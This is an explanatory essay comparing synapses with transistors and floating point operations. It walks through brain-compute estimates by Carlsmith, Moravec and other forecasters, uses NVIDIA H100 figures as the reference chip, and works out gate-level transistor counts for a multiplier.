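# Can synapses be equated with transistor operations when brains are compared with computers?

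## What do a synapse, a transistor and a floating point operation each do?

A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on and off, and computer chips consist largely of transistors and the wires between them. The mathematician John von Neumann gave numerical estimates of the brain's processing in a book published in 1958, after his death. Since the 1980s, engineers and futurists, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, have used such estimates to predict when computers would match people. They estimate how much processing the brain does per second, convert that into computer operations, and work out when a computer that fast will be available. The predicted date depends mostly on the conversion, which is usually based on synapses.

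Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the number of synapses in a human brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The H100, an AI chip that the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, or about 10¹¹. These counts don't show how many transistors a synapse is worth. If it were worth one, a brain would be worth between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s. But a synapse might do the work of thousands of transistors, or a transistor, which can switch more than a billion times a second, might do the work of a great many synapses. Comparing them further requires looking at what each part does.

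### One signal through a synapse

A neuron (nerve cell) has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive and combine most of its input, and an axon, a long fibre that carries its output away and branches at the far end. A typical synapse joins the tip of an axon branch to a dendrite of another neuron across a very thin gap. Carlsmith cites a count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, give or take 8 billion, with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

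Nobody has a good count of the synapses, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Some neurons also have far more than the average. Eichler, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, cite modelling that gives a neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses, about three times as many as its counterpart in a rodent. Dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many of these synapses sit, provide a separate check. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the number of spines in the human cortex at about 100 trillion, which is again 10¹⁴.

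Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions (charged atoms) different on its two sides, which maintains a voltage across it. If that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This signal is called a spike, or action potential. It is all-or-none, meaning that a neuron that barely crosses the threshold produces much the same spike as one that crosses it easily.

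The spike travels down the axon to the synapses at its ends, where it opens another set of channels and lets calcium in. The calcium can make small sacs, called vesicles, merge with the membrane and release a chemical transmitter into the gap, but this doesn't always happen. Carlsmith quotes a textbook range of under 0.1 to over 0.9 for the probability of release at a single site, so at some synapses nine out of ten spikes release no transmitter. A "synaptic event" here means the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not it releases any transmitter.

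When transmitter is released, it diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. The usual excitatory transmitter in the cortex is glutamate, and Eichler and colleagues describe two main receptors for it. AMPA receptors pass a fast current, while NMDA receptors pass a slower, longer one and are blocked by a magnesium ion in a way that makes them very sensitive to activity that arrives at the same time. Either current pushes the receiving neuron's voltage towards its threshold. An inhibitory synapse uses a different transmitter and pushes the voltage away from the threshold. Neighbouring support cells then clear the transmitter from the gap.

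Each such push is small. In their review *Neural Networks*, the physicists Horner and Kühn (1996) estimate that a neuron typically needs about 100 incoming spikes within about 10 milliseconds to fire.

The synaptic weight is the average size of the effect that one synaptic event has on the receiving neuron, counting the events in which no transmitter is released. For example, a synapse that releases transmitter one time in five, and moves the voltage by half a millivolt when it does, has the same weight as one that releases every time and moves the voltage by a tenth of a millivolt. The two still behave quite differently from one spike to the next.

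Synaptic weights change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds, as when a burst of spikes depletes the supply of vesicles. Others last for years, and most neuroscientists think they underlie memory. So a synapse both passes signals and stores a record of past ones.

How often all this happens depends on the firing rate, the number of spikes a neuron sends per second. According to Carlsmith, most rates recorded in living brains fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, though some neurons can exceed 100 for a while.

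The simplest mathematical model of a neuron throws away nearly all of the above. Horner and Kühn write it as

νᵢ = Φ( Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ νⱼ − ϑ )

where νⱼ is the firing rate of sending neuron j, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the synapse from j to i, ϑ is the threshold, and Φ is some function that rises with its input. In words: multiply each input by its weight, add up the results, compare the total with a threshold. In this model the synapse's entire contribution is one multiplication and one addition to a running total. Horner and Kühn are open about what it omits, including any effect of where on the dendrite a synapse sits.

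### One signal through a chip

A transistor has a channel that can carry current and a control terminal whose voltage turns the channel on or off. High voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0. The output of one transistor can set the control voltage of another, so engineers can wire them into chains of any length. Each change between on and off is one switching operation, which computes almost nothing by itself.

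A logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes a one-bit function. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the standard design uses six transistors. Gates can be combined to make an adder. To add two binary digits, one gate produces the sum digit (1 if exactly one input is 1) and an AND gate produces the carry (1 if both are). A circuit that repeats this for each column, feeding each carry into the next, can add numbers of any length. Binary multiplication works like ordinary long multiplication but is easier, because each row is either a shifted copy of the top number or all zeros. For example, 5 × 3 is 101 × 11 in binary, and the rows 101 and 1010 add up to 1111, which is 15.

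Scientific and AI programs mostly use floating point numbers, which have a set of significant digits and an exponent, like 6.02 × 10²³. To multiply two of them, a circuit multiplies the digits and adds the exponents. To add them, it shifts one number until the exponents match, adds, then shifts and rounds the result. A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one such calculation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. (Chip makers write "FLOPS" for the rate, so a teraFLOPS is 10¹² operations per second.) A multiply-accumulate, in which a circuit multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, counts as two FLOPs. In the simple model of the neuron, the same calculation happens at each synapse, which is a large part of why the comparison with AI hardware looks so natural.

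A clock keeps all of this in step. At each tick, small storage circuits capture the gates' settled outputs and pass them to the next stage. The H100's clock ticks a little under two billion times a second.

A chip is least like a brain in where it gets the numbers it computes with. A little memory sits beside the arithmetic circuits, but most is in separate chips next to the processor, which has to fetch every weight from there before using it.

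### A reference chip

Every calculation from here on uses the H100. NVIDIA's technical account of the design (2022) gives the transistor count and describes the Tensor Cores, 528 blocks of circuitry that only perform multiply-accumulates on grids of numbers. The other figures come from NVIDIA's published specifications for the SXM version of the chip, which is made for large servers.

| H100 (SXM version) | |
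| --- | --- |
| Transistors | 80 billion |
| Speed, 16-bit arithmetic, dense | 989 teraFLOPS, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W |

NVIDIA's product page lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, twice the figure above, because it assumes "sparsity", meaning that half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. NVIDIA states in a footnote to the datasheet that the rate without sparsity is half as high, and the lower rate is safer for comparisons. The figure of 80 billion transistors is for the full design, which has 144 processing blocks. The chip on sale uses 132 of those blocks, and many of its transistors handle storage and control rather than arithmetic.

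Memory bandwidth limits how much of the H100's arithmetic capacity a program can use. At 3.35 terabytes a second, the H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If it used each 16-bit weight for only one multiply-accumulate, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. To keep them busy, a program has to use each number it fetches about 300 times. A synapse doesn't have this limit because its weight is stored where it is used.

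A computer can also run out of memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights, as much memory as 125,000 H100s have. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimates cover only arithmetic and assume that memory and bandwidth are adequate, so a FLOP/s figure of this sort cannot show by itself that a particular machine is big enough.

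By 2026 the H100 is no longer a leading chip. NVIDIA lists Rubin, which is two generations newer, at 4,000 teraFLOPS of dense 16-bit arithmetic, with 288 GB of memory, 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. Rubin has about four times the H100's transistors and 16-bit speed, which is a small difference beside the uncertainties in the comparison with brains.

### Two ladders

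Both machines have levels, each built from the one below it.

| Brain, from the bottom up | Chip, from the bottom up |
| --- | --- |
| Ion channel: a protein pore that lets ions through or blocks them | Transistor: a switch that passes current or blocks it |
| Synapse: passes a weighted signal to the next neuron | Logic gate: computes a one-bit function |
| Neuron: combines thousands of inputs and fires or stays silent | Arithmetic unit: adds and multiplies numbers |
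| Circuit: many neurons that together do a job, such as detecting motion | Program: a sequence of operations that does a job, such as labelling a photograph |

Sharing a row in this table doesn't make two components equivalent, and the dispute over synapses and transistors is about which components to pair. The bottom row's pairing of ion channels with transistors is defensible, since the channels that produce a spike are themselves voltage-controlled switches for electric charge. But a synapse needs many channels, plus the machinery for releasing neurotransmitter, so anyone who accepts that pairing ought to put the synapse somewhere above the transistor. The neuron model with its multiply-accumulates puts it higher still, at the level of the arithmetic unit.

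It is easy to switch from comparing synapses with transistors to comparing them with whole computer operations without noticing. Horner and Kühn first compare synapses with the smallest structures on a chip. They give a synapse as 0.1 micrometres across, a fifth of the size of the structures in 1996 chips, and say that synapses pack onto a dendrite about a thousand times more densely, at 10⁹ per square millimetre. (The H100 has about 10⁸ transistors per square millimetre, so synapses are now only about ten times denser.) A few lines later they assume that each spike through a synapse is one "elementary computation", get about 10¹⁵ a second for the brain, and compare that with the 10⁹ elementary operations a second of a computer of their day. This second comparison matches a synaptic event with a whole computer operation, which takes a great many transistors.

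The result depends more on what a synapse is equated with than on anything else in the calculation. At 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, the brain equals one H100 chip if a synaptic event is worth a FLOP. If a synaptic event is worth one transistor switching, one H100 equals a thousand brains, because even if only one in a hundred of its transistors switches at each clock tick, the chip performs more than 10¹⁸ switchings a second. If synapses are instead matched to transistors as parts, ignoring speed, the brain is worth up to 12,500 H100s. These answers differ by a factor of about ten million, although they all assume the same biological facts.

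Which pairing is right depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. Carlsmith gives the analogy of asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. The question has no answer until someone specifies a purpose, such as carrying the same traffic, and the number of bricks needed for that need not have anything to do with how the steel is arranged. Someone who wants to copy a brain's workings in software has to decide which details of the synapse to keep, and each one adds computation, whereas someone who wants a machine that does the same tasks may be able to drop most of them. Carlsmith estimates how much arithmetic would be enough to do the tasks, and says explicitly that the estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything like a FLOP.

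## Why do forecasters count each synaptic event as an operation?

Most estimates of the brain's computing power come from one multiplication:

operations per second = number of synapses × mean firing rate × operations per synaptic event

The first two factors give the number of synaptic events in a brain each second. Only the third compares synapses with computers, by converting those events into computer operations. Forecasters use this formula mainly because neuroscientists have rough figures for the first two factors, while nobody can measure a brain's computation directly. Forecasters had to choose the third factor themselves. One operation per event was the obvious choice, because a synapse in the simple model of a neuron only multiplies and adds.

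Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. The lowest values and the highest values give:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so on this estimate a brain has the computing power of between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s. That range spans four orders of magnitude. Two come from biology, one from the synapse count and one from the firing rate, and the other two come from the FLOPs per event. One FLOP covers adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, and the rest are an allowance for whatever else a synapse might do.

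### Counting the events

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the same range for the number of synapses as Carlsmith. It also gives a more precise figure of 164 trillion synapses, plus or minus 17%, for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Since the neocortex alone has more than 10¹⁴ synapses, the bottom of the range is probably a little low, but not by enough to matter in a calculation this rough.

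Firing rates are more contentious. Electrodes pick up active neurons more readily than quiet ones, so recordings tend to overstate the average. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. He gives most weight to calculations like that of the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who in 2003 estimated the rate from the brain's energy supply. Lennie got an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex, or 0.94 with assumptions that all understate the energy spikes use. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

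Recordings from people suggest somewhat higher firing rates. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives typical baseline averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in the human cortex and hippocampus (a region involved in memory). The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. If the true average were 10, the top of his range would rise to 10¹⁸.

The formula also counts no operations for a synapse when no spike is arriving, which Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, a thousand to ten thousand times the number of synaptic events. He regards the wasted updates as a problem for hardware designers rather than a sign that the brain's tasks require that many operations. That seems right, but a machine with exactly the estimated FLOP/s would have to be very efficient at skipping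 synapses where no spike is arriving.

A model of the brain has to work out when each neuron fires as well as what each synapse contributes. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his own summary of the research, Carlsmith (2020) allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modelling firing. With 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. Including it therefore at most doubles the total, which makes no difference at this level of precision. He thinks learning probably fits in the same range too, but is less sure.

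### Six versions of the same sum

Carlsmith quotes nine published estimates that use this method. The table below shows six of them, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the engineer Carver Mead (a founder of neuromorphic hardware, which uses electronic circuits modelled on neurons and synapses), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Where an author gave separate figures for the number of neurons and the synapses per neuron, the table shows their product.

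| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | What one signal counts as | Total per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | one synapse operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Mead 1990 | 10¹⁶ | 10 | one "complex operation" | 10¹⁶ (the factors give 10¹⁷) |
| Freitas 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | one bit, with 64 bits to a FLOP | 10¹² |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits, each counted as an operation | 10¹⁷ |
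| Kurzweil 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | one calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | one FLOP | 10¹⁵ |

Every forecaster here except Freitas counts a signal as one to five of their chosen units. Their synapse counts differ by a factor of 100 and their firing rates by a factor of 200, so nearly all of the spread in their totals comes from these biological estimates, as Carlsmith concludes for the whole group. Freitas's total is several hundred times lower than Tegmark's, mostly because he divides by 64 to convert bits into FLOPs. Bostrom also started from bits but counted each one as an operation, so the same signal counts as 320 times as many operations in his calculation as in Freitas's, and neither figure is based on a measurement.

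The estimates by Merkle, Mead, Bostrom and Kurzweil all fall between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, partly by luck. Kurzweil assumed a hundredth as many synapses as Mead and twenty times the firing rate, and Mead's factors do not multiply to his total. By Lennie's figures, a cortex that averaged 13 spikes a second would need more energy than the whole body uses, so Bostrom's 100 cannot be an average. Kurzweil's 200 corresponds to a reset time of five milliseconds, which he cites in a later book, so it seems to be a connection's maximum rate, not its usual one. If all four had used one spike a second and kept everything else, their totals would run from 10¹⁴ (Kurzweil) to 10¹⁶ (Mead), a range ten times as wide.

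Even close agreement between the estimates would be weak evidence that they are right, because all of them chose the third factor, the number of operations per synaptic event, in about the same way. If ten people value a house by multiplying its floor area by the same price per square metre, they can get similar answers even if the price is wrong. Carlsmith likewise calls the helpfulness of these estimates "strongly correlated", since none of them is a good guide if the basic approach is wrong. Merkle did check his event count in another way, by estimating the energy that spikes use as they travel, and got about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, but this did not test how many operations each event should count as.

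When someone does change the third factor, the total changes greatly. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event, to cover interactions within dendrites, and his figure for simulating a particular person's brain rose to 10¹⁹. Others have asked how much computation it would take to reproduce the brain's physical workings in software. At a workshop that Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote up in 2008, participants thought three levels of detail were the most plausible for a working copy of a brain, and the estimates for those were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, finds that published estimates of every kind range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

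AI Impacts's own estimate also seems to count synaptic events, although it is stated in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a supercomputer can follow the links in a network. AI Impacts puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Carlsmith cites AI Impacts elsewhere for 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, and multiplying those figures gives exactly the same range, so following a link seems to be the same as a synaptic event. AI Impacts found roughly 500 FLOP/s for every TEPS in a small sample of supercomputers, and uses that ratio to reach about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The calculation is then the usual formula with 500 FLOPs as its third factor, which reflects how engineers balance communication and arithmetic in supercomputers.

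### Starting from the retina

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power without counting synapses. He started with the retina, the thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye, because he thought he understood its job. He asked how much computing a robot needed to do the same job, then scaled up to the whole brain. The retina processes the image before sending it to the brain along the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million axons from neurons called ganglion cells.

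His calculation, first published in 1988, goes like this:

1. Treat the retina as doing two jobs, detecting edges and detecting motion.
2. Divide the visual field into a million patches, one for each fibre of the optic nerve.
3. Allow 100 calculations for each detection, which is what such operations had taken in Moravec's own work on robot vision.
4. Allow ten detections per patch per second, since people stop seeing separate images at about ten frames a second.
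5. Multiply: 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina.
6. Scale up by mass and volume. Moravec put the brain at about 75,000 times the weight of the retina and rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the brain.

The third step makes the method attractive because Moravec had built machines that detected edges and knew roughly how much computation that took. Nobody has built a machine that shows how many operations a synaptic event requires. Merkle tried both methods in the same work. His retina calculation gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second, between a hundred and ten thousand times less than his estimate from counting synapses. This gap is good reason to doubt at least one of his conversions from brain activity to computer operations.

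But the retina does more than Moravec allowed for. Carlsmith lists several functions that neuroscientists have since described: the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapts to a huge range of light levels, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Ten frames a second may also be too few, because people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes a second, as Moravec acknowledged.

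More recent models of the retina suggest much higher figures. Two groups trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, one in salamanders and the other in primates. Carlsmith estimates that these networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though this involves a lot of guesswork about how they would scale to a million cells. Moravec wanted a program that finds edges and movement, while the networks have to reproduce the timing of a cell's spikes and were not designed to minimize computation. Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that his main range is too low. He also finds it surprising that Moravec's omissions could account for such a large gap.

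Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is no more certain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Its mass is 4,000 to 100,000 times as great, a wide range because published weights for the retina differ by a factor of 20. Multiplying Moravec's 10⁹ by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and multiplying the neural-network estimates gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the tissues differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons had evolved to be unusually tightly packed, so counting neurons would undervalue the rest of the brain.

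The retina also may not be a fair sample of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, it does one specialised job, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. Still, some of the retina specialists Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it.

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that the retina has about a billion synapses, although Carlsmith could not tell where the number came from. If it is right, Moravec's figure of 10⁹ calculations a second works out to one calculation per synapse per second, which is what the counting formula gives with one spike a second and one operation per event. The neural network models imply 10,000 to 100,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. The retina therefore gives the simple count some support if it mostly detects edges and motion, but very little if the exact spikes matter.

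### How much is enough?

Both methods produce a figure in FLOP/s. Carlsmith asks only whether that much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, not whether it is the brain's equivalent. He compares this to working out how many bricks would do the job of an old steel bridge. Someone might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning the smallest number that would do, because they have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

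The estimates are meant to show how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be much lower. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the work, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the minimum for those tasks would be fairly close to the brain's own computing power, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

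He sorts the things that people might mean by "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups, and finds a problem with each:

- The FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks by any method at all. Forecasters often seem to want this number, but the brain is a single example of how to do the tasks, and studying one example does not reveal the cheapest way.
- The FLOP/s required to do the tasks in a brain-like way. Someone then has to say how brain-like. A strict standard might demand a model of every molecule and a loose one might accept any program with the right outputs, which is the first meaning again. It is hard to justify a stopping point in between that picks out one number.
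- The FLOP/s required by a system that people could actually find, through training or engineering. The answer then depends on which kinds of search can find which kinds of system, and that is a large question in its own right.
- Some other analogy with manufactured computers. The H100 has a rated capacity, for example, so perhaps the brain has one too. Carlsmith argues that such analogies either turn into one of the first two meanings or raise new questions of their own.

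Asking what is enough avoids having to choose, because many numbers can be enough at once. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, so is 10¹⁶.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks. He puts the probability that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%, partly because of physical limits on how much the brain could compute with the energy it has. His median estimate for one type of brain model is also around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These are the personal estimates of someone trained in philosophy. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

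### What the count still assumes

Carlsmith claims that the estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything like a FLOP. This is easy to accept for Moravec's method, because Moravec compared the outputs of the retina and a program without considering how the retina produces its output.

A synapse count depends on how the brain works. Carlsmith justifies the count by arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only through the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right will therefore do the cell's job, even if nothing in the model resembles the cell. Meteorologists, for example, simulate storms with floating point arithmetic, although air doesn't do arithmetic. Their grid must be fine enough to capture the storm, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event must likewise be enough to capture how a spike affects the receiving neuron.

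So the claim holds, but the formula still depends on an assumption about how simple a synapse's effect is. An estimate of 100 FLOPs per event leaves some room for complications, but one FLOP leaves almost none, because a single addition is enough only if a spike's effect amounts to adding a fixed number. Assuming one FLOP is therefore very close to saying that a synaptic event does the work of an addition. If the effect also depends on, for example, which neighbouring synapses were active a moment earlier, a program that only adds fixed numbers will get the neuron's output wrong, even with a more accurate synapse count.

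The count can also be too high. Carlsmith imagines someone applying this method to an NVIDIA V100, an older AI chip, without knowing how it works. They might count one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and about 10⁹ ticks a second, they would get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10¹⁴. The same calculation for the H100 gives a figure about 150,000 times too high. On Carlsmith's terms the overestimate would not be false, because that much computing power would still be "enough", but a forecaster who waited for a computer that fast would wait far too long.

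Neuroscientists cannot yet rule out that synapses are also too low a level to count. Many neurons seem to carry the same information, perhaps because individual neurons are unreliable. In one study that Carlsmith cites, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions. A machine without noisy parts might need to model only those dimensions. Carlsmith finds the arguments that his range is too high more convincing than those that it is too low, mainly because of possibilities like this and because evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells.

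### The count in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the formula and still disagree about its inputs. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on neuromorphic engineering, multiplies a mean rate of 0.7 spikes a second by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses to get 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. The paper calls equating a synapse's activity with a multiplication "undoubtedly reductive", but keeps the comparison because modern AI is built on multiplications.

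*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead uses the highest rate at which a neuron could fire. A neuron needs a short time to recover after each spike, which by the paper's estimate limits it to 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second and gives a total of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is more than a thousand times the other paper's result, almost entirely because of the higher firing rate. A chip's rated FLOP/s is also a maximum, but a chip can run near it for hours, while by Lennie's figures a brain could not come close to powering all its neurons at 1,000 spikes a second.

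In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), the philosopher Derek Shiller uses Carlsmith's figure to forecast how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist by 2050. One of his methods is to divide the world's future AI computing capacity by the amount one mind would use, which he takes to be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain. He points out that brains do not do floating point arithmetic and that any translation is rough. But he describes the figure as the amount "needed to replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way", while Carlsmith's headline claim is only that it is probably enough. Shiller considers a case in which digital minds have 10²⁴ FLOP/s between them in 2045. That is room for a billion human-sized minds if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but if 10¹⁵ is merely enough, it is room for at least a billion and perhaps far more.

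*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much machine thinking a civilisation could power if it put all its energy into computing, measured in brains of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Sharma bases this figure on reviews that count synaptic events as floating point operations. He calls it a yardstick and says that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of silicon would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. The paper gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, which leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's range. At the efficiency Sharma assumes for 2026 hardware, the world's present energy supply would support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or two billion brains. Shiller's figure would give 20 billion, and Carlsmith's range would give 200 million to two trillion.

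## How many transistors does it take to do the work of a synapse?

Calling synapses the brain's transistors may mean that one synapse corresponds to one transistor, or that one synaptic event corresponds to one transistor switching. The first comparison makes a brain equivalent to thousands of H100s, while the second makes it equivalent to a tiny fraction of one. The results differ because transistors can switch much more often than synapses receive spikes. If each synapse received one spike a second and every transistor switched at every tick of the chip's 1.8 GHz clock, the results would differ by a factor of 1.8 billion.

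An estimate of how many chips equal a brain therefore means little until we know what was counted. New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%*, a news article about a new electronic device, mentions that replicating the brain's capabilities may theoretically take thousands of H100s. Counting either one transistor or one byte of memory per synapse would give that answer, because the H100 has as many bytes of memory as transistors.

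A transistor used as a switch only turns a current on or off, so neither claim is likely to be literally true. A more useful question is how many transistors an engineer would need to do what a synapse does.

### Building a multiplier from gates

In the simplest model, a synapse multiplies its input by a weight. Suppose both are 8-bit numbers, which can each take 256 values. We can then work out how many transistors it takes to multiply them from the logic gates required.

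Digital chips use transistors in pairs, one that conducts when its input is high and one that conducts when it is low. One pair makes an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, needs a pair for each input, or four transistors. An AND gate is a NAND gate followed by an inverter, so it needs six transistors.

A half adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits, uses four NAND gates and an inverter, or 18 transistors. A full adder adds three digits, so it can include the carry from the previous column. It can be built from nine NAND gates with 36 transistors, but the standard design merges some of the gates and needs only 28.

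An 8-bit by 8-bit multiplier can then copy long multiplication:

1. Multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other. This takes 64 AND gates: 64 × 6 = 384 transistors.
2. Add up the eight rows of digits that result. This takes seven additions with eight adders each, or 56 adders. Eight of these only ever have two digits to add, so half adders will do: 8 × 18 = 144 transistors.
3. The other 48 have to be full adders: 48 × 28 = 1,344 transistors.

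The total is 1,872 transistors, or roughly two thousand. Faster designs have somewhat different counts, but precision matters more, because the count grows with roughly the square of the number of bits. The same method gives about 400 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier and 8,100 for a 16-bit one.

The circuit also has to store the weight and add the product to a running total. Standard on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so an 8-bit weight takes 48. A 24-bit running total needs 24 full adders, or 672 transistors. That brings a simple multiply-accumulate circuit to about 2,600 transistors.

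A circuit that handles spikes one at a time doesn't need the multiplier, which accounts for most of these transistors. A spike is all-or-none, so the circuit only has to add the weight to the total, which takes about 720 transistors. AI chips need multipliers because the numbers in an artificial neural network are more like firing rates than single spikes. If a neuron fires ten times in a second, a circuit can add the weight ten times or multiply it by ten once. Multiplying loses the timing of the spikes, but where timing doesn't matter, one multiplication does the work of ten synaptic events.

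A great many synapses can also share one adder, because an adder that works a billion times a second can serve them in turn if each receives only about one spike a second. The only transistors belonging to a particular synapse are then the 48 that store its weight. A designer could therefore give each synapse 48 transistors or 720, and each spike would still set off about the same amount of switching.

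Real synapses do more than this circuit does. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, points out that they also filter their input over time and adapt to it, which takes complex circuitry to do digitally. Synapses also fail at random to release transmitter, a process that is elaborate in biology but may take very few transistors to copy. Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, model it as a coin flip for each spike and describe it as extremely easy to build into hardware. In a digital circuit, it needs little more than an AND gate and a source of random bits, which many synapses can share.

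Estimates that try to include everything are much higher. One online comment, *So true 8-bit equivalent analog multiplication requires about 100k carriers/switches*, suggests that a full synaptic operation takes 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. That count covers reading and multiplying the weight, sending the result down the wire, updating the receptors and, in some cases, handling signals that travel backwards. It is an informal estimate and not a circuit design, but it is a reasonable reminder that two thousand transistors perform only the multiplication.

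### Dividing up a whole chip

A finished chip gives a much larger figure than a single multiplier. For the H100:

8 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 1.8 × 10⁹ cycles per second ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵ transistor-cycles per FLOP

A transistor-cycle is one transistor for one clock cycle, whether or not it switches. A multiply-accumulate is two FLOPs, so it takes about 290,000 transistor-cycles. This is more than a hundred times the 2,600 transistors in the simple circuit.

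Most of the difference comes from transistors on the chip that don't do the arithmetic. At its rated speed the H100 performs about 275,000 multiply-accumulates per tick. Its multiply-accumulate circuits are larger than the one above because they also handle exponents. But even if each had 10,000 transistors, they would make up less than 4% of the chip's transistors. The others mostly store numbers, move them, control the work, or do arithmetic in other formats.

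General-purpose processors have a similar overhead. Mead (2023) notes that engineers use far more than one transistor per operation, and cites a figure of about a million transistors per processor core for floating point arithmetic. Such a core typically performs dozens of these operations at once, which suggests tens of thousands of transistors for each.

The figure of 1.4 × 10⁵ overstates how many transistors switch for each FLOP. A gate switches only when its inputs change, and a memory cell may hold the same bit for millions of ticks. Circuits for number formats that a program isn't using don't switch. The 80 billion transistors also include processing blocks that are disabled in the chip as sold. A FLOP takes about 14,000 switching events if one transistor in ten switches at a typical tick, and about 1,400 if one in a hundred does.

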